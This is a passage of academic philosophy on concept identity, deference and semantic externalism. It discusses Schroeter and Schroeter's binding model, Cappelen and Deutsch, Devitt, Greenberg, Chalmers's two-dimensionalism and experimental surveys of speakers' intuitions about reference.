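Laura and François Schroeter can explain why the newspaper reader takes the later gene count to correct the earlier one without supposing that her criterion gave authority to future biologists. On their view, she has been part of a single tradition of using the word "gene" all along. Both reports belong to that tradition, so she can presume they are about the same topic.

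Schroeter and Schroeter accept that deferential criteria may give the right verdicts about Putnam's elms and Burge's patient. They think internalism has more trouble explaining what makes two thoughts, whether in one person or two, express the same concept. A theory of how each thought gets its reference doesn't explain this by itself.

### What sharing a concept involves

Everyone who shares the concept *elm* must be thinking about the same kind of tree, but thinking about the same thing is not enough to share a concept. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. Someone can believe that Hesperus appears in the evening and doubt that Phosphorus does without contradicting herself, so the two names express different concepts.

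When someone thinks about Hesperus twice in a row, she takes both thoughts to concern one thing without working this out. She can't coherently suppose that Hesperus is not Hesperus, and no observation of the planet could make her more certain that it is. Schroeter and Schroeter call this the appearance of *de jure* sameness. By contrast, the sameness of Hesperus and Phosphorus appears to her as *de facto*, since she could rationally have doubted it and needed evidence to accept it. The appearance of de jure sameness can be misleading, and it disappears when she asks whether two of her thoughts were about the same object.

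Ordinary reasoning depends on de jure sameness. Suppose Bert thinks that people with arthritis should see a specialist and that he has arthritis, and concludes that he should see a specialist. His argument is valid as it stands only if his thoughts about arthritis are de jure about the same thing. Otherwise he would need another premise connecting the two topics. If Bert thinks he has arthritis in his thigh and his doctor denies it, they directly contradict each other only if their thoughts are also de jure about the same thing.

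### Matching criteria

Schroeter and Schroeter call the traditional account of concept identity the *matching model*. In its simple version, two thoughts express the same concept if and only if they are associated with exactly the same reference-fixing criterion. This works well for a criterion such as "unmarried man", which directly specifies what falls under the concept. Two people who use that criterion must be thinking about the same things wherever they are.

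Deferential criteria are a problem for the simple model because what they pick out depends on the thinker's surroundings. Bert and Ernie have the same criterion for "arthritis", but their doctors use the word differently, so the simple model gives them a single concept with two extensions. On the hedged version, two thoughts express the same concept if and only if they have the same criterion *and* occur in contexts that are alike in the respects relevant to that criterion. Bert and Ernie then have different concepts, as Burge claimed. Two thinkers who meet both conditions must refer to the same thing, whatever their shared context is like.

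### Binding thoughts into a tradition

In the simple version of the *binding model*, two thoughts express the same concept if and only if a certain causal and historical relation, R, connects them. Belonging to the same family is a relation of this kind. One can't discover that two people are cousins by examining each separately, because they are cousins through their common grandparents.

In *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, Schroeter and Schroeter describe these connections in more detail. Within one person, R works through something like a mental file, a store of beliefs and dispositions that the person automatically treats as concerning one topic. The file changes as the person learns and forgets, but each stage inherits beliefs from earlier stages. Between people, R works through language. When the reader sees the word "gene" in a newspaper, she automatically connects it with her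 own file for the word, without first comparing her criterion with the journalist's. Chains of such connections lead back to the biologists and to earlier speakers she has never met.

The binding model also changes the unit that a theory of reference interprets, from the individual thought to the whole tradition. On the matching model, each thought gets its reference from its own criterion, and two thoughts refer to the same thing if their criteria and contexts match. On the binding model, the theory assigns a reference to the tradition, and each thought normally inherits it. The facts relevant to that assignment include what has caused people to use the word, how they have used it, and what interests the practice has served.

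To interpret "free will" in this way, an interpreter might first ask why people distinguish free actions from others. Perhaps they mainly want to explain what caused an action, or to know whom to praise and blame. The interpreter then asks what best serves that interest, given the facts about human action. People can disagree at either step and still be discussing the same thing. In *A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh apply a similar account to lawyers discussing topics such as defamation and culpability.

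The simple binding model also has a counterexample, a case from the philosopher Gareth Evans. "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo mistakenly took it to name the large island off the coast, and later speakers followed him. The name now refers to the island, even though an unbroken chain of uses connects us with the original speakers and no one knowingly changed what it referred to.

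Schroeter and Schroeter therefore also qualify the binding model. Two thoughts express the same concept if and only if R connects them and nothing defeats the presumption that they refer to the same thing. In the Madagascar case, the early and late uses differ so much that no single place fits both. The best interpretation divides the tradition into an earlier part about the mainland and a later part about the island.

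If biologists have used "gene" for one purpose throughout, the later count corrects the earlier one. But if classical and molecular geneticists differed so much in their purposes that the tradition needs dividing, both counts may be true. The binding model therefore gives the newspaper reader a reason to presume that the reports conflict, but no guarantee that they do.

### Why deference makes concepts unstable

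The main argument against combining the matching model with deference is that speakers who defer have different criteria from the experts they defer to. Putnam's deferential criterion for "elm" is to find the criterion that tree experts use and treat it as authoritative, while the botanist he relies on may pick out elms by their leaves and bark, without deferring to anyone. (Experts who defer back to Putnam would create a circle, which is a separate problem.) On the matching model, Putnam and the botanist therefore have different concepts. The hedged version doesn't help, because it still requires the criteria to match.

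Two people who both defer can also have different concepts. Someone shares Putnam's criterion only if they would defer to the same people as he would in every possible social situation, including those that never arise. Suppose that Putnam defers to botanists and his neighbor defers to foresters. The table gives invented figures for how many of the same 100 trees each person's concept applies to in three scenarios. The scenarios differ only in how people use the word "elm".

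| Scenario | Putnam, who defers to botanists | Neighbor, who defers to foresters | Botanist with her own criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botanists and foresters both use "elm" narrowly | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Only foresters use it broadly | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Botanists and foresters both use it broadly | 60 | 60 | 40 |

The botanist's column stays at 40 because, like the rheumatologist, she defers to no one. If the first scenario is actual, all three people are talking about the same 40 trees. But their columns all differ, so no two of them share a concept.

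A single person's concept can also change over time. If Putnam comes to trust foresters rather than botanists, he moves from the first column to the second. Schroeter and Schroeter say that his concept may change many times as he learns more about elms and whom to trust. They conclude that appealing to deference makes the instability worse.

Deference makes Bert and his doctors refer to the same disease. But Schroeter and Schroeter say that this co-reference is only de facto, without the guarantee that comes with sharing a concept, because Bert would have referred to a wider range of ailments if he had deferred to Ernie's doctors.

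A two-dimensionalist can resist part of the argument. Primary intensions depend on what a speaker would conclude after ideal reflection, not on whom she trusts today. If Putnam switches to foresters because he has learned something about botanists, his original criterion may already have implied that he should switch once he learned it. In that case his concept would have stayed the same, just as Alf's did when he stopped relying on his teacher about synecdoches. This reply explains away many apparent changes of concept over time, but not those in which a person's deeper standards change. Putnam and the botanist would also still have different concepts, since they would reach different conclusions about the third scenario even after ideal reflection.

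On the binding model, people in unconnected communities cannot share concepts, which makes concepts unstable in a different way. We share none with Donald Davidson's swampman, an imaginary creature with no causal connection to our linguistic community, or with the inhabitants of Twin Earth, even for things that are exactly alike on both planets. Schroeter and Schroeter admit that many philosophers will find this implausible. They reply that ordinary talk about sharing "concepts" serves several purposes, so every systematic theory will conflict with some of it.

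### The psychological advantage

Schroeter and Schroeter claim that the binding model fits better with how thoughts come to seem de jure about the same thing. When Bert's doctor says that arthritis is a disease of the joints, Bert immediately takes the remark to be about the same thing as his own thoughts. He would do the same if a guru told him that doctors are not experts on arthritis. Yet his ultimate criterion depends on complicated dispositions he may never have thought about, such as whom he would trust after learning all the facts. His mind probably doesn't compare these dispositions with the speaker's every time he hears the word.

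Schroeter and Schroeter add that even a mind that compared criteria would need some direct way of binding thoughts together. To compare the criteria attached to two thoughts about Hesperus, it must first have grouped several dispositions as all belonging to one of those thoughts. If it could group things only by comparing criteria, that grouping would require another comparison, and so on without end. They think it is simpler to suppose that minds bind the two thoughts directly as well, since minds must bind some things directly anyway.

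This seems right as an account of how the appearance of sameness arises. It is weaker evidence about what concepts are, because an internalist can agree that a mental file creates this appearance and still hold that the criterion determines what the thoughts in the file refer to. The hedged binding model also allows apparent sameness to differ from actual sameness, as another example shows.

In a modified version of a case from Paul Boghossian, a man sees Pavarotti floating in Lake Taupo in New Zealand and is later moved to Twin Earth without knowing it. Years afterwards he sees Twin Pavarotti floating in a hotel pool and concludes that Pavarotti is floating again. He takes both thoughts to be about one singer, but Schroeter and Schroeter hold that his memory is about the first singer and his perception about the second, so his argument equivocates between two concepts. He is not irrational,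 since no amount of reflection would reveal the mistake.

François Recanati and Simon Prosser keep the thinker's reasoning valid by letting the content of his memory change. For Recanati, the memory gradually stops being determinately about either singer, while for Prosser it may come to be about Twin Pavarotti, who was never at Lake Taupo. Schroeter and Schroeter object that a true and well-supported memory would then become worthless merely because the thinker had moved. Their own view preserves the memory, but only by giving up the idea that a careful thinker can always tell whether he is using one concept or two. They allow that Recanati's and Prosser's accounts may better explain how a person actually reasons at a given moment, but they want concepts to provide a standard by which thinkers can correct their reasoning over time.

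### The epistemological advantage

The second claimed advantage concerns inquiry. People investigating a topic may discover that almost any of their assumptions about it is false, including assumptions about how to identify it and which experts to trust. On the matching model, some of these assumptions make up the criterion, so giving them up means changing the concept. Their new beliefs then no longer have direct logical relations to their old ones. To keep those relations, they would have to hold on to an assumption they have discovered to be false.

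Valente, who defends internalism, acknowledges a similar difficulty. If people today have the same concept of an atom that John Dalton had in the early nineteenth century, that concept seems to have survived major revisions to the rule that is supposed to constitute it. Valente leaves cases like this for future work.

This is the stronger of the two advantages because it concerns what people are entitled to conclude as well as how things seem to them. An internalist might again reply that the true criterion includes what a thinker would say after all the revisions, so successful inquiry never requires her to abandon it. But we would then need some reason to think that Dalton's understanding already settled how he should classify particles that nobody had yet imagined. Brigandt raised the same doubt about biologists and genes.

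### Problems for the binding model

Schroeter and Schroeter describe the binding model as a general structure that several theories could fill in, including causal theories of names. The 2016 paper does not specify the relation R. Their later account, based on mental files and language comprehension, is more specific, but it makes concepts depend on long chains of connections. One might worry that a link running through centuries of speakers has little to do with the immediate appearance of sameness that concepts were meant to capture. Schroeter and Schroeter accept that a thinker may not be able to tell that she shares a concept with a distant speaker, but they point out that matching models have the same consequence.

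The presumption of co-reference needs a similar explanation. If we had to work out what each thought refers to by itself before we could say when the presumption fails, we would no longer be interpreting the tradition as a whole. Schroeter and Schroeter answer that we should divide a tradition when two incompatible interpretations of it are equally good and each fits the interests of a different group of participants. This works well for Madagascar, because speakers collected information about the mainland in one period and about the island in another. The answer is less clear when the same people pursue both interests at once, as some biologists do with genes.

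The binding model must also make concept identity transitive, so that if my concept is the same as yours and yours is the same as hers, mine is the same as hers. Kripke's example of Paderewski, who was both a pianist and a politician, makes this difficult. A man hears the name used for a pianist and for a politician, concludes that they are two people, and keeps a mental file for each. Both files belong to the public tradition about the one real Paderewski, so each seems to express the public concept. Yet the man can believe that one Paderewski was musical and the other wasn't without contradicting himself, so his two concepts must differ. Schroeter and Schroeter regard this as a compelling objection to their definition as it stands. They propose that the man is not fully competent with the public concept and that the definition needs another condition to exclude such cases, but they don't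 formulate that condition.

Gradual change is a further problem. After ten years on Twin Earth, the traveler's new thoughts are plainly about Twin Pavarotti rather than Pavarotti, but they didn't switch on any particular day. If thoughts on neighboring days always share a concept, then by transitivity thoughts on the first and last days share one too. Schroeter and Schroeter treat sharply bounded concepts as an idealization, like the assumption in the ideal gas laws that molecules are points that do not interact. The idealization is useful as long as we don't apply it to the transitional period. They add that matching models also have vague boundaries, because no sharp line separates the dispositions that belong to a person's criterion from those that don't. This is a fair reply about vagueness, but it doesn't help with the Paderewski case, which involves no gradual change.

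### Schroeter on the norms behind scrutability

Laura Schroeter raises a related objection to Chalmers's larger project in her 2014 comments on *Constructing the World*, where she questions the step from weaker forms of scrutability to A Priori Scrutability. She argues that the stronger thesis is plausible only given controversial norms for answering questions of the form "what is x?", and that externalists have good reason to reject those norms.

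The binding model suggests another possible norm, under which Bert would find out what arthritis is by looking for an interpretation that he and the other people in the tradition could justify to one another. His own standards for correcting his beliefs would count as evidence, but they could be as mistaken as the beliefs. On the two-dimensional view, by contrast, Bert's own standards determine the answer when applied with full information and perfect reasoning.

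Chalmers's main argument for the step moves any empirical information the reasoner needs into the antecedent, which he calls *frontloading*. Heck objects in *Against Frontloading* that this argument needs further premises that would establish A Priori Scrutability by themselves and are arguably far stronger than it. Heck is skeptical of the thesis, but explains in *The Frontloading Argument* that the objection is only to this argument for it. Chalmers (2014) replied to Schroeter and two other critics in *Front Loading and Fregean Sense*.

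Frontloading answers the externalist well if the complaint is that Bert lacks some fact, such as how doctors use a word. It answers a complaint about norms less clearly, because Bert could have the added facts and still not know how to weigh them. A defender could reply that an ideal reasoner follows the correct norms, whatever they are, and so would still know the conditional a priori. That may save scrutability, but if the correct norms differ from those implicit in Bert's present understanding, it is harder to claim that his present understanding determines what he refers to.

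### How a two-dimensionalist can reply

One reply is to individuate concepts partly by context, as in the hedged matching model. Schroeter and Schroeter cite a similar proposal by Chalmers. They also describe an alternative in which Bert and Ernie share a concept with different extensions, as two people do when they say "here" in different places. Both options give a consistent account of Bert and Ernie, but neither answers the instability argument, which concerns people such as Putnam and the botanist, who share a context but have different criteria.

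Valente's defense of internalism goes further by dropping the requirement that people share concepts to communicate. He accepts that referring to the same thing is not enough for communication. In an example from Brian Loar, Smith says of a man on television, "He is a stockbroker." Jones thinks Smith means a man they see on the train. The two men are the same person, but Jones has still misunderstood the remark. Valente proposes that people can communicate and genuinely disagree while using different concepts, if those concepts are conceptually guaranteed to apply to the same things.

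This fits the case of Putnam and the botanist. Putnam's criterion for "elm" guarantees that he refers to whatever the relevant experts call "elm". As Schroeter and Schroeter say, it is contingent which trees those are, but he can know a priori that he and the experts are talking about the same ones. Jones has no such guarantee about the man on television.

Putnam and his neighbor are a harder case for the proposal because they defer to different professions. They refer to the same trees only because botanists and foresters happen to agree, which neither criterion guarantees. Yet the two men seem able to have an ordinary argument about whether elms grow quickly. An internalist could say that both ultimately defer to the same wider community. That may be true of most speakers, but the internalist would have to show it for each pair of people who seem to disagree.

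Another reply is that a full description of a scenario already includes the tradition, such as who learned a word from whom, what they were looking at, and which remarks they accepted. The description must leave out what the word refers to, but it can include the causal history that the binding model relies on. If Bert would take this history into account on ideal reflection, his primary intension already reflects it. Similarly, a modern speaker who learned the full history of "Madagascar" would presumably conclude that she had been talking about the island, as the binding model also implies.

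This reply largely succeeds as an account of reference, but it doesn't make two people's criteria match, so it doesn't show that they share a concept. A two-dimensionalist could accept the binding model's account of sharing and still use primary intensions to describe how each person reaches her verdicts. Primary intensions belong to particular uses of a word, so people don't need to have the same one. Schroeter and Schroeter themselves allow that different ways of individuating concepts may suit different purposes.

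A disagreement about reference remains when a speaker's considered verdict conflicts with the best interpretation of the tradition. After learning everything about the history of "Madagascar", someone might insist that the original users had the right to decide what it names, and that her own word has therefore always referred to the mainland. If this is her ideal verdict, her primary intension picks out the mainland. Schroeter and Schroeter require only that an interpretation treat a speaker's own standards as generally reliable. They could therefore say that, despite her deference to the original users, she has been referring to the island, because she learned the name from people who used it for the island and has filed all her information about the island under it.

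## The view that deference does not fix reference

Someone who learned "Madagascar" from people talking about the island may refer to the island even if she has resolved to follow the name's original users. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, hold that deference in general does not fix what words refer to. As externalists, they think speakers share meanings because of causal and historical connections between them. On their view, which they call pure externalism, a speaker can have the right connections without deferring to anyone in intention or behavior.

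Cappelen and Deutsch reject two requirements that other externalists have accepted. Under *expert deference*, non-experts use certain words, such as "arthritis", competently only if they defer to experts. Under *communal deference*, which Cappelen and Deutsch find in Kripke, a speaker must intend to use a word with the reference it already has. In Kripke's example, a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides it would suit his pet aardvark lacks this intention. Cappelen and Deutsch regard both requirements as remnants of internalism, because both make a shared meaning depend on a shared state of mind.

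### Asking a jeweler

Cappelen and Deutsch rely on the distinction between epistemic and semantic deference. A customer who asks a jeweler whether her ring is gold may defer to him in either way. If her deference is only epistemic, her question is already about gold when she enters the shop, and the jeweler's test helps her answer it. If it is semantic, her willingness to mean whatever he means by "gold" is part of what makes it a question about gold.

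One way to tell these apart is to consider someone who has lost the willingness to defer. A customer who thinks all jewelers are dishonest can still suspect that her ring isn't gold. She has lost a way of finding out, but she is still wondering about the same metal.

Cappelen and Deutsch read Putnam's division of linguistic labor as a claim about epistemic reliance. They point out that the word "deference" doesn't occur in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* or in Burge's paper on arthritis. In the decisive step of his argument, Burge stipulates that the community uses "arthritis" more widely. The argument would work as well with a proper name, where no experts are involved. Max knows little about Alfred except that he is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin had received the name and taken the job, Max might have heard the same words, but he would have been thinking about the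 twin.

This seems right about Burge's final step. Bert's readiness to accept correction matters earlier, as a reason to deny that he had a private concept that covered thighs. But there it is evidence of what he meant, and a person can mean something without giving that evidence. Putnam's position is less clear. Michael Devitt, in an essay in ProtoSociology's *Modernization in Times of Globalization II* (2011), cites another passage in which Putnam speaks of giving up the right to be the authority on what his own words denote. Devitt traces talk of "deferring" to a 1973 paper by Gareth Evans, who was criticizing the causal theory of names.

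### Gurus, anarchists and missing experts

Whatever Putnam and Burge intended, the view that deference to experts fixes reference might still be right. Cappelen and Deutsch first ask who the experts would be. A leading specialist on arthritis may speak only Mandarin, and it is hard to see how she could affect the meaning of an English word. A linguist may know everything about the word "arthritis" and nothing about joints. A doctor who speaks English as a second language may be a world authority on the disease and wrongly believe that the English word covers conditions outside the joints. If only doctors who use the word correctly count as experts, their use can't also determine which uses are correct.

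The circle is less worrying if doctors set the standard as a group, since one doctor can then misuse the word by her colleagues' standard. But it is still unclear which colleagues count, for instance if most of them use a Latin term and are careless with the English one.

The main argument uses counterexamples modeled on Kripke's. Kripke showed that people can refer to Gödel while knowing almost nothing about him, or while believing falsehoods. Cappelen and Deutsch claim that people can be just as ignorant or mistaken about deference:

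- Someone may want to defer to experts on arthritis but think that the experts are religious gurus.
- Someone may misunderstand deference, for example by thinking that it consists in saying "yes" to whatever an expert says.
- There may be no experts. Nobody is an expert on tallness. Cappelen was once on a flight with, as he puts it, all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, people could still have talked about quotation.
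- Someone may refuse to defer because he thinks experts are part of a machinery of repression.

All of these people still seem able to talk about arthritis, tallness or quotation.

Similar cases challenge the view that communal deference fixes reference. A philosopher who thinks the notion of reference is incoherent never intends to preserve a word's reference, but he talks as intelligibly as anyone else. Alfred the Anarchist learns from a neighbor that her newborn, Alpha, cries at night. He has read Kripke and trained himself not to form the intention Kripke requires. Yet when he says "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much", he seems to be talking about the baby.

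Kripke appealed to the intention to defer when explaining how names change their reference. Cappelen and Deutsch answer that Marco Polo never decided to stop following the original users of "Madagascar". He was confused about what they referred to, so a missing intention to defer doesn't explain the change. They add that deference wouldn't be sufficient to fix reference either. If Bob means cat by "dog", Max can't make his own statement "I own a dog" mean that he owns a cat just by intending to follow Bob.

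### Primary intensions without usage

If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, one reason for putting usage into primary intensions disappears. Putnam refers to elms although he can't tell them from beeches, so it seemed that his criterion must work through people who can. This inference assumes that he needs a criterion. On the pure externalist view, his word refers to elms because of its history, even if nothing in his understanding would pick them out. Botanists' usage may have helped give the word its reference, as Alpha's parents gave her a name, without being part of what Putnam understands. The dependence on usage would then appear in the word's contextual intension, and ordinary concepts would need no primary intension that mentions usage.

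A two-dimensionalist can reply without offering a rival theory of reference. Suppose Putnam learns everything about each tree in a row, including its DNA, but nothing about how anyone uses words. He can't say which trees are elms, but he can once he learns which ones people call "elm". He already knew all the botanical facts, so this can't be epistemic deference about trees. His disposition to accept correction therefore shapes what he would ideally conclude, whatever makes his word refer to elms.

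The pure externalist can answer that Putnam is treating usage as evidence of which kind of tree his word is historically connected with. This account of his reasoning is coherent and keeps usage out of the meaning of "elm". But Putnam would still need facts about usage to reach his verdict, and a primary intension defined by such verdicts would still vary with those facts. The remaining dispute is whether the verdicts determine what the word refers to or are only judgments about it.

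The appeal to ideal verdicts also deals with several of the counterexamples. A person who trusts gurus would presumably stop trusting them once he knew how little they knew about joints. Someone with a mistaken theory of deference can still have the relevant disposition, since having it doesn't require a theory. Nobody has to defer about tallness, because the accommodation strategy lets the criterion vary by speaker and by word.

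People who refuse to defer are harder to accommodate. Cappelen and Deutsch anticipate the suggestion that Alfred defers in his behavior despite his principles. They reply that nobody has specified this behavior, and they conjecture that whatever someone specifies, they can stipulate that Alfred avoids it and gets by some other way. But the stipulation makes their own verdict less secure. Suppose Alfred has been calling a toddler upstairs "Alpha", and the neighbors explain that Alpha is the newborn. If he says that he mixed up the children, he has accepted a correction. If he understands their explanation and still calls the toddler "Alpha", he begins to resemble the owner of the aardvark. Alfred's case shows that a speaker doesn't need a policy of deferring, but it is much less clear that someone who would never adjust his use of a name to anyone else's could keep using it with its public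 reference.

### Devitt on borrowing a word

Philosophers who explain meaning by use have a particular reason to appeal to deference, since experts and lay people use many words very differently. Paul Horwich identifies a word's meaning with a basic disposition to accept certain sentences containing it. This disposition explains the rest of the word's use. For "Aristotle", it is a disposition to accept "This is Aristotle" while pointing at him. Most people who use the name have never had that disposition. Horwich says they use it with the same meaning as the experts because they are disposed to accept correction from acknowledged experts, and because their use conforms to the experts' to some extent.

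Devitt doubts that anyone could build a satisfactory theory of reference on deference. Many people who know little about the bearer of a name don't realize how little they know, so they aren't inclined to defer. Others can't identify the experts, or they defer to someone who only seems to be one. Everyone who could point at Aristotle is dead. Some people who could point at the novelist Kingsley Amis may have outlived him, but those who defer to them can no longer acquire the habit of accepting "This is Kingsley Amis" while pointing at him.

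Devitt's deeper objection is that the appeal to deference contradicts the use theory. If the meaning of Putnam's word "elm" is whatever explains how he uses it, that meaning must be something about Putnam. The botanists' disposition can't explain his behavior. His willingness to adopt their usage when they correct him might explain why he would come to mean what they do, but this implies he doesn't mean it yet.

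Chalmers's theory avoids this contradiction because it defines a primary intension by the verdicts a speaker would reach after all corrections. Accepting a correction then reveals a criterion the speaker had all along. The theory can also handle deference to dead experts, since the description of a scenario can include them. But Putnam and the botanist still have different primary intensions, whereas Devitt thinks they mean the same by "elm". His evidence is that experts readily describe an ill-informed speaker as believing *that elms are deciduous*, in the same words they would use for a colleague, and that such descriptions successfully explain what people do. A two-dimensionalist would have to attribute that success to the secondary intension, which the speaker and the experts share.

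Devitt prefers the term *reference borrowing*. People who witness a naming, or who later encounter the thing named, acquire an ability to refer to it by that name. Others acquire the ability by hearing the name in conversation, and can pass it on. A speaker's use of the name refers to its bearer as long as her ability has the right causal history. She need not remember whom she learned the name from, or even know that she borrowed its reference.

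Devitt says that borrowing is in some sense an intentional act, but that the act occurs when the hearer learns the word. She must process what she hears in a particular way, but she may not be aware of doing so and needs no thoughts about reference. Alfred can meet this condition despite his principles, which explains why his slogan about meaning what he wants to mean has so little effect on his conversation. The account also allows for the aardvark's owner, who heard the name and put it to a new use.

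### Newton, the judge and the jazz listener

Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, extends the attack on deference to theories of thought. Burge persuaded most philosophers that a person can have thoughts involving a concept without having mastered it, as Bert does with arthritis. Greenberg calls this *incomplete understanding*. It is hard to reconcile with theories that explain what it is to have a concept in terms of dispositions that amount to mastery. On informational theories, a person has the concept of jazz if a certain mental symbol reliably varies with the presence of jazz. On inferential-role theories, she must be disposed to make the inferences that define the concept. Defenders of both usually add that a person can have a concept by deferring to people who have mastered it.

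Greenberg describes several thinkers who seem to understand a concept incompletely without deferring. A judge who wrote before courts had encountered economic theory may have reasoned with the concept of expected utility, unaware that anyone else had it. Newton had many correct thoughts about the limits of particular series, but his best attempts to explain what a limit is were confused, and nobody else fully grasped the concept either. In an example from Burge, someone who fully understands "sofa" comes to believe that sofas are really religious artifacts or works of art. She knows what everyone else thinks and believes they are wrong.

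A critic could insist that these people have other concepts, which they do fully grasp. Greenberg's main response is that if deference doesn't help the theories even when it is present, their defenders have no good reason to accept the deferential cases and dismiss the rest.

Most people who think about diabetes or megabytes only revise their use of the word when they notice that it differs from other people's. If deference required more than this, it would cover too few cases. But a tendency to revise doesn't give someone an expert's dispositions. Suppose a listener sorts 100 recordings into jazz and not jazz, and gets 35 wrong. An expert friend overhears him discuss 8 of the 35 and corrects him each time. He still gets 27 wrong, so his thoughts don't vary reliably with jazz. The friend may also be absent, stay silent or make mistakes when she is tired. One could describe ideal conditions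 under which the listener would get every recording right, but Greenberg suspects that this would amount to saying that everything happens as it must for him to get them right.

Jerry Fodor, who holds an informational theory, thinks that deferring to experts is using them as instruments. Greenberg replies that the listener would at best be tracking the expert's corrections, including the mistaken ones. Fodor's theory also requires the listener's mistaken uses to depend on his connection with jazz, but they don't, because he would keep making the same mistakes if he could no longer recognize his friend.

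Christopher Peacocke, who holds an inferential-role theory, adds separate conditions for people who haven't mastered a concept. Such a person can have thoughts involving the concept *red* if he sincerely uses the word, knows that it names a color, and defers to his linguistic community. Greenberg objects that Peacocke doesn't say what this person has in common with someone who has mastered the concept. And once a theory has an extra clause for deference, nothing in it rules out further clauses for Newton and the judge.

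Greenberg tentatively proposes instead that having a concept consists, at least partly, in being responsible to its standards, whether or not one is disposed to meet them. Deference can make a person responsible to a standard, as a promise can, but belonging to a community or taking part in an activity might do so too. The proposal explains why Bert's remark about his thigh is a mistake even before he meets his doctor. But it is only a sketch, and the hardest case for it may be Newton, who would have been responsible to a standard that nobody could yet state.

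Chalmers and Jackson can avoid the problem with the jazz recordings. Their theory appeals to what the listener would conclude from a complete description of the scenario, which can include how experts use "jazz" and the features of every recording, so he doesn't need to acquire his friend's dispositions. Newton doesn't need anyone to defer to either if, on ideal reflection, he would have accepted later mathematicians' definition of a limit. But Greenberg also argues that idealization helps only thinkers who already have the relevant competence. A two-dimensionalist must therefore claim that Newton's understanding already settled what a limit is, which is as doubtful as the parallel claims about Dalton's atoms and the biologists' genes.

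### Experiments on speakers' verdicts

Whether people defer about meaning, and to whom, is partly an empirical question. Most experimenters have studied the related question of whether people apply words such as "water" by appearance or by underlying nature. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2019), in *Proposition d'une enquête empirique sur les intuitions « externalistes » des locuteurs*, found three experimental studies of externalism about natural-kind terms that reached conflicting conclusions. Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) took their results to refute essentialism, and externalism with it. Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja (2009) drew the opposite conclusion. Genone and Lombrozo (2012) favored a hybrid view, on which speakers sometimes rely on descriptions and sometimes on a word's causal history.

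Jylkkä and his colleagues also asked participants who changed their minds whether their first answer had been correct and whether it had been justified. A person who calls her first answer justified but incorrect treats the new information as a correction about a subject she already had in mind, just as Bert treats what his doctor tells him. This helps to show that she hasn't switched to another meaning, but not that she defers to other people about meaning, since she may be relying on scientists only for facts about the substance.

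Three later experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) indicate that ordinary speakers give weight to both appearance and underlying nature, and that their judgments vary by degrees with a sample's similarity to familiar ones. In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann ran two experiments with variants of the Twin Earth story in which people constantly apply a word such as "water" or "salt" to a different kind of thing. The results indicate that lay people think the word's reference eventually switches. The participants therefore treated usage as affecting reference, much as it did for "Madagascar". But a pure externalist can accept this result, because a community's practice can change what a word refers to without anyone deferring.

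De Brabanter and Leclercq designed a survey that addresses deference more directly. They planned an online pilot with a limited sample of French speakers. Participants first sort pictures into four sets. For "furniture", the pictures show a chair, a bookcase, a piano, a carpet and a corded telephone, and the sets range from "definitely furniture" to "definitely not furniture". They then receive a prompt and may sort the pictures again. The standard questionnaire covers eight words. Each participant sees one prompt for five words, sees all four prompts in varying order for two, and rates sentences on a seven-point scale for the last.

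The last column of the table gives the most natural interpretation of a change after each prompt.

| Prompt | Version for "furniture" | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Community usage | How often American students listed each object as furniture, from 90% for the chair to 1% for the telephone | Deference to ordinary speakers about meaning |
| Personal definition | A checklist of features, such as being movable or useful for storage | Reliance on one's own criterion |
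| Current experts | A dictionary definition | Deference to experts about meaning |
| Future science | A new discipline that separates furniture from household appliances | Deference to the nature of the thing, or acceptance of new facts |

The dictionary prompt comes closest to isolating semantic deference. Participants already know what a piano is like, and the definition adds no fact about pianos, so someone who reclassifies the piano after reading it is probably deferring to the dictionary about what the word means. The future-science prompt is harder to interpret. A similar prompt for "bird" describes discoveries that would exclude some species now thought to be birds. A participant might reclassify those species because she defers about meaning, or because the discoveries show that they don't meet her own criterion for being a bird.

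De Brabanter and Leclercq also foresaw that a prompt might draw attention to a second sense of the word. They therefore ask people who change their answer whether they now understand the original sense better or think the question concerns a different sense. We can use this question to tell correcting an answer from switching senses, but not to tell whether someone has learned about the word or about the thing it refers to.

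The 2019 paper is a proposal and reports no results. *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism*, which describes the same project before any testing, lists "summer" and "rape" along with "contract", which the proposal had already mentioned. The project aims to find out whether people treat such words as they treat "bird", by deferring ultimately to the nature of the thing. In an unpublished conference talk, Leclercq and De Brabanter (2023) said that their investigations among lay speakers show that this kind of deference extends beyond natural-kind terms. The finding would suggest that people sometimes treat neither dictionaries nor current experts as the final authority. It wouldn't refute Cappelen and Deutsch, who deny that reference requires deference but can accept that deference is common.

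*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) raises a more general difficulty, since participants in its experiments, as in some earlier ones, contradicted each other and themselves. The paper concludes that probably no single theory of reference fits all natural-kind terms, and that some are descriptive, some causal-historical, some ambiguous and some hybrid. It attributes the contradictions to a lack of competence with the terms, and faults experiments that use unfamiliar words or fantastical stories. De Brabanter and Leclercq's survey mostly uses familiar words, but one of its terms names a fictional natural kind, and its story about a future science of furniture is rather fantastical. Contradictory answers are a problem for two-dimensionalists as well, because a quick response to a strange story may be poor evidence of what a speaker would conclude after ideal reflection.

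## Whether a base description of the world must include facts about usage

On the two-dimensional view, Putnam could know the DNA of every tree in a row and still be unable to say which ones are elms until he learned which ones people call "elm". So a description of the world must supply facts about usage if an ideal reasoner is to identify the elms for him. PQTI, the base that Chalmers and Jackson propose, covers physics, experience, the speaker's place and time, and the fact that there is nothing more, but it seems to leave out language.

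Omitting facts about usage from the base leaves a gap only if a reasoner can't derive them from the facts about physics and experience. In that case, the base would have to list them too, such as who applies "elm" to which trees. This would make the base larger. Listing semantic facts, such as that "elm" refers to a certain kind of tree, would be more drastic and could make the scrutability thesis trivial.

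### From sounds to usage

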